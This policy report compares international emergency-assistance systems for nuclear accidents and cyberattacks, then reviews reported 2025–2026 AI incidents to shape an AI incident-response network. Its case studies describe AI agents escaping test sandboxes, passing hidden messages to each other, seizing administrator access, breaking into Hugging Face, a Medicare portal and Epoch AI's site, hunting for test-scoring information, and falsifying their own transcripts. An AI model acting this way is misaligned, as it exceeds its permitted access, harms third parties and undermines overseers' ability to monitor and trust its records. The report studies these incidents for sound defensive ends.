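Governments have built separate systems for responding to nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. Comparing GOARN with them helps show which of its rules may suit only epidemics and which may suit any emergency in which one country borrows another's experts. The nuclear system has a treaty that sets out who is liable if a foreign expert causes harm. The European Union's newest cyber scheme pays private firms, which GOARN doesn't normally admit.

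### The treaty on nuclear help

Governments adopted the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force in February 1987. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, passes on requests for help and coordinates the response if the requesting state wants it to.

Under Article 2, a state can request help from another state, directly or through the IAEA, or from the IAEA itself, even if the accident happened elsewhere. The drafters presumably had fallout in mind, but the rule would suit AI well, since a model that disrupts hospitals in one country may be running on servers in another. The requesting state must specify the help it needs or, if it can't, work this out with the helper. Every state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms. It may refuse,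 but even a quick refusal is useful because the requesting state can then ask someone else.

Article 3 puts the requesting state in overall charge of the help within its territory. The helping state should consult the requesting state and name a person to keep immediate supervision of its own staff and equipment. Under GOARN, WHO supervises the experts instead of their employers. The nuclear arrangement suits teams that arrive with their own vehicles and instruments and have trained together. But a country that accepts teams from five states has five team leaders, and its own officials have to coordinate them unless they ask the IAEA to do so.

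Article 6 requires the requesting state and the helper to protect confidential information and to use it only for the agreed assistance. The helper must also "make every effort" to coordinate with the state before telling the public about its work. This is weaker than GOARN's clearance rule for scientific papers, because the helper can speak publicly even if the two do not agree.

Article 7 allows an assisting state to help for free or to ask for reimbursement. When it chooses, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities, among other things. It can also waive or postpone reimbursement later. Because the assisting state has to give its terms when it answers a request, the requesting government should know before the team arrives whether it will have to pay.

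### Who is liable when a helper causes harm

GOARN's terms for experts deal mainly with harm to the expert, through insurance. The Assistance Convention also deals with harm that the expert causes. Under Article 8, foreign staff can't be arrested, prosecuted or sued in the requesting state for what they do in the course of their duties. The state can't seize their equipment either. This protection applies only if the assisting party has notified the requesting state of each person and the state has accepted them. The staff must obey local laws and stay out of domestic affairs.

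Article 10 covers claims for death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. The requesting state promises not to sue the helper, and to handle and pay for lawsuits from third parties. It also compensates the helper for injured staff and lost equipment. These obligations do not apply in cases of wilful misconduct by the individuals who caused the harm.

Suppose similar terms applied to an AI incident, and a foreign expert told a hospital to disconnect a server that, unknown to anyone, controlled the alarms on a ward. If a patient died, the family could still bring a claim, but the government that invited the expert would handle the defense and pay any compensation. This seems fair, because the government chose to ask for help and the expert had to act quickly in an unfamiliar system. Without such protection, an employer's lawyers could easily stop an expert from going, or insist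 on advice too cautious to be of much use.

The protection extends to companies as well as officials, because Article 10 covers "other legal entities" acting on the helping state's behalf. A government could therefore send a developer's engineers under similar terms. The article covers only harm done while providing assistance, so a developer whose model had caused the incident would still be liable for the incident itself. Lawyers might dispute for years which damage came from the model and which from the repair.

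When a state joins, it may declare that it isn't bound by the main immunities or the claims rules, or that it won't apply the claims rules in cases of gross negligence. A helper therefore has to check the requesting state's declarations before sending anyone. An AI network would be better off with one set of terms that every member accepts, even if those terms protected experts slightly less.

### A register of national teams

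The Convention obliges states to tell the IAEA, "within the limits of their capabilities", which experts, equipment and materials they could lend. States can do this through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), which dates from 2000, the same year as GOARN. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists the specific kinds of help that states register, including decontamination, laboratory analysis of soil and food, and estimates of a person's radiation dose.

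A registered team can include companies. When the United Arab Emirates joined the network in 2024, it listed a nuclear energy company and two hospitals alongside its regulator, according to Gulf Today (2024). But another state can't call on them directly, because each mission still needs the UAE's approval. Registration therefore shows the IAEA whom to ask for help, much as GOARN membership does, but doesn't guarantee that help will be sent.

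The network has grown slowly. It had 36 members when Brazil joined, 41 in November 2023 after Italy registered (IAEA, 2023), and 43 by the end of 2024, a third of the 129 states party to the Convention. The rest aren't necessarily breaking the treaty, since many may have no specialists to spare. Still, a legal duty to list experts has brought in fewer countries than one might expect, which supports starting an AI network by consent alone, as GOARN's founders did.

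RANET has prepared more of its paperwork in advance than GOARN has. Its manual, in effect since August 2018, contains a sample request, a sample mission plan and a list of team leaders' duties (IAEA (2018)). A government that has never asked for nuclear help can start from these instead of drafting its own during an accident. AI incidents will probably surprise officials even more, and a model request would be one of the easiest things for a new network to produce.

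### More exercises than missions

The IAEA held 13 exercises between July 2024 and June 2025, according to its annual report on nuclear safety (IAEA (2025)). The largest simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant and lasted 36 hours. Romania sent a mock request for assistance, and field teams from eight countries, including Canada, Israel and Moldova, travelled there to practise measuring radiation. This tested whether the teams could get their people and instruments across borders, which a discussion around a table would not.

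The same report says less about real missions. It mentions "recent requests for equipment" through RANET, which were one reason to revise the manual, but doesn't say how many there were. In the clearest recent case, Ukraine has received equipment and other help through the network since Russia's invasion, with the IAEA coordinating. These requests suggest that countries may want equipment as much as experts. A government might likewise want secure computers or analysis software from an AI network before it wants visiting experts.

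The IAEA also has 29 permanent experts at its emergency centre in Vienna, which can call on more than 200 others, according to the agency's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. In June 2026, with nuclear sites in the Middle East at risk from fighting, the Director General told the IAEA's board that experts were on standby to go to the region (IAEA, 2026). GOARN has nothing quite like this permanent team, although WHO's own emergency staff fill some of the same role.

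### Private firms on contract

The European Union instead hires responders to cyberattacks in advance. The EU Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a set of contracts with private security firms. In August 2025 the European Commission signed an agreement giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the Reserve (European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025)). The money covers three years, and the Reserve was due to begin work by late 2025, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025).

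A hospital or power company under attack can get help from the Reserve's firms but can't call them directly. The request goes through the country's computer emergency team or its authority for cyber crises, according to eeNews Europe's *ENISA to manage €36m EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. The EU's own institutions go through CERT-EU, their shared emergency team. ENISA evaluates the requests. The incident has to be "significant" or "large-scale", or equivalent to a large-scale one, so the Reserve doesn't cover ordinary break-ins. Countries outside the EU can qualify if they take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the Reserve.

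This chain has an advantage over letting each victim ask for help separately. If attackers hit 40 hospitals in one night, the national authority can decide which ones need the firms first. But the chain also adds at least two decisions before anyone starts work, and no published response times yet show how long these take.

ENISA chose the firms through public tenders and checked whether they are controlled by EU states, their nationals, or owners from specified eligible countries (ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*). This protects governments from having to open their networks to a firm controlled by a hostile state. A similar rule would cause trouble for AI. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a strict ownership test could exclude the people who know the models best.

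Even so, the Reserve is good evidence that responders needn't come from non-profit institutions. Unlike many GOARN partners, a firm under contract has already agreed to supply people and has a financial reason to do so. If an expert day costs about €1,500, which is only a guess, €12 million a year would buy about 8,000 days, compared with the roughly 4,900 a year that GOARN has averaged worldwide. The Reserve's figure would be lower if the firms also charge for being available.

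Paying firms to respond has drawbacks too. In a large attack, a firm may have its own clients to protect, and a contract can require it to supply staff without ensuring that it sends its best. The firm may also sell the victim new services afterwards, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the problem.

Ukraine can now call on the Reserve too, after EU governments approved its inclusion (EEAS's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, says Moldova was included in 2024, but the Act wasn't in force then, so either governments agreed this in advance or the date is wrong. No one is known to have used the Reserve to respond to a real attack yet, so its value in an emergency is unproven.

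### Europe's rapid response teams

EU countries also have Cyber Rapid Response Teams made up of government experts. Lithuania proposed them in 2017 under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for joint defence projects. The first team went on standby in 2019. The defence ministers of Croatia, Estonia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania later signed a memorandum under which countries take turns leading the team on standby (Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence).

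A Cyber Rapid Response Team originally had eight to 12 experts. By 2025 the project had 12 member countries and 20 to 22 experts, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2025). The teams can help EU members, EU institutions and military missions, and partner countries. They use their governments' software tools while a group of companies and states develops a shared set.

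The teams have had six known activations.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ukraine | Team ready in under 24 hours, journey postponed |
| November 2022 | Moldova | Search for weaknesses in government systems |
| March 2023 | Mozambique | Support for the EU's military training mission |
| May 2024 | Moldova | Search for weaknesses |
| June 2024 | Lithuania | Protection of the European Parliament election |
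| October 2024 | Moldova | Two teams during a presidential election and a referendum |

The teams were first activated when Ukraine asked for help in the week of Russia's invasion. The European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022) presented this as a success for European cooperation. PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2024) claims that the team was ready to deploy in less than 24 hours. GOARN needed 48 hours during SARS, and the cyber team was probably faster because its experts were on rotating standby, so nobody had to search for them. But Lithuania's defence ministry then postponed the journey because of the "changed situation on the ground" (Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence), and the participating states looked at other ways to help. Being ready within a day is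 of limited use if the country has become too dangerous to enter, although cyber experts can do part of their work remotely.

The October 2024 mission to Moldova was the largest. Moldova's cyber agency asked for it, and eight countries sent experts to Chișinău. They first learned how the government's systems were arranged. They then worked with Moldovan colleagues to look for weaknesses, partly by attempting controlled break-ins, and to watch for attacks during the vote (L24's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment*). PESCO credits them with strengthening Moldova's resilience but gives no figures, such as how many weaknesses they found or how many Moldova had fixed a year later.

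Most of these missions were preventive, and at least two of the countries, Moldova and Lithuania, knew their election dates months ahead. European governments have shown that they can pool cyber experts and send them abroad, but these missions provide little evidence of whether the teams could restore a country's systems after a successful attack.

### Costa Rica and Albania in 2022

Two attacks in 2022 did require that kind of help, and in both cases it came mostly through separate arrangements with friendly governments and companies.

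In April 2022 the criminal group Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded a ransom, which the government refused to pay. The tax and customs systems were offline for weeks. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. At the end of the month a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff went back to paper records.

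The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all offered Costa Rica help, but it had to deal with each of them separately, soon after its new government took office. Spain provided software to protect government computers against further ransomware, which did not require a team on the ground. In March 2023, almost a year after the first attack, the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, too late to help with the initial response but in time to prepare for future attacks.

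Albania's government networks came under attack on 15 July 2022, and officials had to close the website that citizens used for most public services. The government asked Microsoft's incident response team to lead an investigation, and the FBI also helped. The investigators blamed attackers backed by Iran, who had been inside the network for about 14 months. Iran denied involvement. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September, and another attack disrupted its border control system a few days later. US Cyber Command, a military organisation, later sent a team that spent about three months searching Albanian networks for intruders.

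Microsoft was well placed to investigate because the victims ran its software, but this also gave it a conflict of interest. The attackers had entered through an old flaw in a Microsoft product that Albania hadn't updated. To its credit, Microsoft said so in its own report. After an AI incident, a frontier developer would likewise have the best evidence and experts, but also the strongest reason to blame the customer. The affected government should use the developer's help but have somebody independent check its conclusions.

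Albania's case also shows how much may depend on an investigation, since the findings led Albania to break off diplomatic relations with Iran. The main investigators were American, so Iran could dismiss them as biased. Experts from several countries might have been harder to dismiss, though Iran would probably have denied the attack anyway.

### The three systems compared

| | Nuclear: RANET | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams |
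|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Request from a state, wherever the accident began | Request through a national authority after a serious incident | Request from a member state, EU body or partner |
| Who supplies experts | States, including their companies and hospitals | Private firms under contract | Governments, through defence cooperation |
| Who pays | The helping state, or the requesting state by agreement | The EU budget | Apparently the governments that send experts |
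| Liability | The requesting state bears most claims, unless it opted out | Presumably set by the firms' contracts | Presumably agreed with the host |
| Access to private systems | Through the host government and the plant's operator | With the consent of the organisation attacked | Mostly government systems, by invitation |
| Real uses | Several, including Ukraine, but the total is unclear | None known | Six activations in 2022–2024, five with travel |

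Like GOARN, all three systems wait for a request and leave the requesting side in charge. They also route requests through a known office, which can be reached without personal contacts. These features have survived in three very different fields, so an AI network should probably adopt them without much debate.

The systems differ most in who supplies the experts and who pays for them, and there is no sign that one arrangement is always best. GOARN's unpaid loans of staff suit public institutions that want the experience. Firms that make their money by selling their experts' time would probably not accept the same terms.

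None of the three gives visiting experts a right to enter a company's systems without its consent. This has been manageable in nuclear emergencies because the damaged reactor is normally in the country that regulates its operator, and in cyber incidents because the victim usually wants responders to see its network. In an AI incident, the developer that holds the records may be neither the victim nor under the requesting state's jurisdiction, so an AI response network would need agreements with developers in advance.

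### Keeping a rarely used roster alive

Emergencies that need outside help are rare in both fields, and rosters go out of date between them as people change jobs, contracts lapse and phone numbers stop working. Article 4 of the Convention requires national contact points for nuclear emergencies to be available at all times, but only 42% of them confirmed the IAEA's test messages in 2024, down from 51% the year before, according to the agency's safety review.

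Some officials may have seen a test message but not confirmed it, and they might respond faster to a real accident. The figure is still worrying because nuclear emergencies have a treaty, a permanent agency and nearly 40 years of practice. An AI network with none of these should expect worse results, and it should publish them so that members whose phone numbers don't work are embarrassed into fixing them.

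GOARN has less of this problem because its core partners practise by doing the work. RANET relies on exercises, which keep the procedures familiar but cost money and can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real accident.

The cyber schemes take a cheaper approach by giving responders useful work in quiet periods. ENISA can convert unused expert days into services that help organisations prevent or prepare for incidents (ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025)), so the EU gets something for its money even in a year without a major attack. The rapid response teams do something similar when they check a country's systems before an election. During the Lithuanian mission, they also tested the procedure for requesting support, according to L24's *Cyber Rapid Response Team assisted in keeping Lithuania's cyberspace safe*.

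Preventive visits also prepare experts and officials for emergencies, which may be the greater benefit. An expert who has already seen how a ministry's network is arranged will need less time to understand it, and the officials will already know the expert. AI responders could spend quiet months helping governments list where they use AI models and practise switching them off. This routine work could gradually expand until every expert is busy with a scheduled visit when an incident occurs. A response network could prevent this by keeping a few people free at all times, as the rotating cyber teams do.

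### When helpers also gather intelligence

A foreign expert who repairs a government's network learns where it is weak. An unrepaired flaw in the tax system, for example, is easy to exploit later, and the government that sent the expert may have an agency whose job is to collect such information. Epidemiologists also see sensitive data, but knowledge of a cholera outbreak is hard to use against a country later.

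The best-funded cyber helpers often have ties to intelligence services or the military. Spain's software for Costa Rica came from its National Cryptologic Centre, part of the Spanish intelligence service. The American team in Albania came from the military command that also carries out cyberattacks. Such teams use what they learn about hostile software abroad to improve American defences. Albania, a NATO member under attack from Iran, had good reason to accept this arrangement. A non-aligned country might prefer help from somebody else, even if it came more slowly.

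Helpers can also look partisan without spying on anyone. The EU's teams monitored Moldovan government systems during a referendum on whether to write the goal of joining the EU into Moldova's constitution. A Moldovan agency had requested the mission (Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment* (2024)), and Russian interference was a serious concern. But opponents of membership could reasonably ask why experts from the EU, which had a stake in the result, had access to those systems that week. A team from a broader group of countries would have been easier to defend.

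The nuclear system has a version of this problem because the IAEA both offers help and inspects countries for signs of weapons work. In February 2026, the IAEA stopped all its field inspections in Iran. The next month, during military strikes on the country, its emergency centre tried to reach the Iranian nuclear regulator and got no response (IAEA (2026)). The fighting alone could explain the silence, since officials may have fled or lost their connections. Even so, a government that distrusts an organisation's inspectors is unlikely to be comfortable with its emergency staff, so an AI network would be wise not to share an office with anyone who enforces AI rules.

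The Convention's confidentiality clause is a partial remedy because it lets helpers use what they learn only for the assistance itself. Applied strictly to cyber or AI incidents, it would be too restrictive, because other countries need to know quickly how an attack works, just as hospitals in Hong Kong needed Guangdong's report in 2003. A better rule might let the requesting state keep everything about its own systems secret but require it to release a description of the attack within a few days.

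Experts will remember what they saw, and breaches of confidentiality would be hard to detect, so practical limits may protect a government better than promises. The government can refuse individual experts by name, as states requesting help from GOARN already can. It can also have visitors work on its machines beside its staff and leave without copies. The team's knowledge of any weaknesses it found becomes much less valuable if the government fixes them soon after the visit.

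## Who responded to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

The main AI incidents so far date from December 2025 to October 2026. Developers, victims and hired firms did nearly all the work of responding to them. As far as is publicly known, no government asked another country for technical experts in any of these cases. Doctors write up unusual outbreaks as case reports, which answer a fixed set of questions so that readers can compare outbreaks. For an AI incident, the useful questions are when it began, who noticed it, who held the evidence, who stopped it, who asked for help, and when outsiders saw the records.

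### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities, and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. According to its August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a run of the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt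 the service and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier alerts as warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded only that some of the alerts "could have triggered an earlier response".

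Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had removed the attacker, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing its credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The company knew that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not whose model they used.

Hugging Face's defence may not have been the only reason the attack faded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, including all the main coordinators the investigators could identify. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents with the attack.

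OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for about a week. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert showed agents moving through OpenAI's own systems, and staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

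A trusted intermediary with both sets of findings might have made the connection a few days sooner. But OpenAI would first have had to report its June and early July alerts to someone outside the company, when its own security leaders hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the main model involved, an experimental one that it never planned to release. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had ended, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI (2026) also reported that agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners.

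During their investigation, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Developers could prevent the same problem for a response network by approving its responders for such programmes before an incident.

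### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike early in its response, to check its understanding of what had happened in the networks. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study why the agents had behaved as they did. METR sent two people and Redwood sent its chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and spent six days at its offices over the next two and a half weeks. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

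The terms covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates, asking the reviewers to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers gave the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. This left them little basis for judging the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, which may have been the best chance to prevent the attack.

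Getting complete records was difficult even with OpenAI's cooperation:

- On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion.
- On the second visit, the reviewers traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their senders and found that most of the senders were missing from these transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.
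- For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the reviewers could check. The enlarged set covered a little over 90% of the activity.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. If the reviewers had stopped there, they would have published conclusions based on less than a third of the evidence and missed one of their most important findings. On the third visit, they discovered that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications they noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Epidemiologists may have to work with incomplete hospital records, but a virus can't alter those records. AI responders will need a copy of the evidence that the agents couldn't reach, because agents can alter the records of what they did.

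Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They also corrected the early explanation of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face inferred that an agent had broken in to cheat on the test, since the company might be hosting the solutions. OpenAI had said much the same in July. The agents' transcripts showed that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, often because their assigned tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's logs were enough to establish what the agents did, but explaining their motives required OpenAI's records.

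The reviewers acknowledged weaknesses in their work. Three people couldn't read transcripts that often ran to millions of words, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers caught several of the agents' errors and expected that there were others. They saw no sign that the model had misled them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out. They also had no access to the experimental model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

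OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review. The reviewers wrote that the text notes every removal important to their conclusions, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. Both views are reasonable. Three outsiders saw over a thousand unedited transcripts within weeks of a serious incident, which is much better than nothing, but they had access only because OpenAI allowed it. A company with more to hide could have offered worse terms or refused access.

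METR wanted a full investigation to trace the behaviour back to particular stages of training and to test whether the developer's repairs would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first. GOARN missions of four to eight weeks would be about the right length for a full investigation.

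In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reported that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Even so, people who already know a developer's systems should be able to start much faster after the next incident than the Hugging Face reviewers, who spent much of their six days working out what their data contained.

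### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read some of the portal's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

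There is no sign that anybody noticed the breach at the time or had to stop the agent. OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days and knew about it for at least 29.

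HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, reports that the warning was a five-paragraph email to an inbox that the agency checked once a day. Staff saw it on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the government's cyber coordinators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not raised the matter when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, although the company had known for weeks. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI's response hadn't been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

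The email described the incident as a security flaw in the portal that OpenAI had found while reviewing its model's activity. This was accurate but incomplete. An official who skimmed the email could easily have mistaken it for one of the routine reports that outside researchers send about weak websites, and missed that a company had lost control of an agent inside a government system.

If Australia had had a contact point for AI incidents that was reachable at all hours, as the International Health Regulations require for disease, the warning might have reached the right people on the day OpenAI sent it, about nine days earlier than it did. A contact point couldn't have shortened the longer delay before OpenAI sent the warning, because only OpenAI had the information.

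The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September and told Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Emails and text messages among officials, which reached parliament on 23 November, show how the government handled the warning, but they do not replace the agent's own records, which OpenAI held. By then the government had finished a rapid review and accepted all its recommendations, including compulsory reporting of such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

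### Tests that reached real systems

Other developers had similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic was running the tests, so it could stop the agents and had their records. The public may have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened.

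Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test environment and reached an outside organisation. Cross was summarising the companies' disclosures for a trade news site, so the count may leave out cases the companies chose not to publish.

Government testers had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (5 August 2026) apparently describes the same tests, in which the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As the operator, the institute controlled the runs and held the records. Having had such incidents might make its staff better AI responders, but the institute could hardly investigate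 an incident in its own tests independently.

The most recent case is from October 2026, and the target, the research organisation Epoch AI, responded somewhat inventively. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see what AI agents do when a task has no solution. It told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the real set of problems, looking for administrators' passwords and internal records.

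Epoch itself noticed the activity. It set up a decoy for the agents to find and a "hotline" for writing to its staff. The decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline 487 messages in three hours, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer. Trajectory moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents returned to the real one. The public learned of the incident on 16 November, 27 days after it began.

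Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this independently. Hugging Face had been in the same position in July. An organisation under attack by agents can usually describe their behaviour in detail, but it has to rely on the operator to learn which model they run on. Trajectory hadn't developed the model it was operating, so a full investigation might have needed records from Epoch, Trajectory and Google.

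On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI still lacked a quick way to act on an alert two months after the Hugging Face incident.

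### Grok and the regulators

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Users only had to upload a photograph and ask. This was an AI incident but not a control incident, because the chatbot was doing what its users wanted.

Governments responded within days, but separately. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists what they did:

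| Place | Response |
|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok |
| United Kingdom | Regulator Ofcom opened an investigation |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok |
| India | Demanded reports on compliance |
| Brazil | Chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents |
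| California | Attorney general ordered xAI to stop |

xAI then blocked such images in the places where they were illegal. Just Security's commentators argue that nobody could have stopped the abuse effectively without countries acting together. That goes a little far, since xAI could have switched the feature off everywhere on the first day, and the threat of losing one or two large markets might have persuaded it to. But they are right that each government could act only within its borders. A ban in Indonesia did nothing for an Indonesian whose picture somebody in another country had uploaded.

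Technical experts would have made little difference, because everybody knew which company was responsible, what the system was doing and who could turn it off. At most, experts could have helped governments without a testing laboratory check that xAI's restrictions worked in their countries.

### A small and selective sample

Half a dozen cases are a weak basis for a design, and these are unlikely to be typical. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued in November. If the numbers are right, the public has heard of about a third of them. OpenAI rejects the charge that it neglected safety and says the whole industry faces such risks. Not all of the 80 incidents were successful break-ins, and the undisclosed ones may well be less serious than the published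 ones.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these may be trivial. A response network would need to sort the serious ones from the rest, and so far only the companies can do that.

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the developers, who decide which incidents to disclose. Public databases don't solve this problem. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, is a short, machine-written summary of what Hugging Face had already announced. It appeared a day before OpenAI admitted its role. A database like this can't reveal an incident that the developer keeps quiet and the victim never notices, as nearly happened in Australia.

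Most of the control incidents also happened in tests or training, often with safeguards reduced on purpose. The operator knew the agents' instructions, had kept their records, and wanted to cooperate once it understood what had happened. A criminal running agents on rented machines would offer investigators none of this. The published cases therefore probably make investigation look easier than it will be in the worst incidents.

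### Which kinds of help were missing

The six cases differ in who was able to notice the problem and who had the records.

| Incident | First to notice | Who held the main records | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on its own systems | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face's defence, the end of many runs, and OpenAI's shutdown |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, weeks later | OpenAI | Apparently the agent finished its task |
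| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear |
| UK institute's tests | Apparently the institute | The institute | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's website | Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Unclear |
| Grok images | Users | xAI | xAI's restrictions, country by country |

Outside experts could have helped least with stopping the systems, because only the operators could shut them down. OpenAI had the technical means to do so on 27 June but lacked a clear rule about when to use them. It has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may halt a run.

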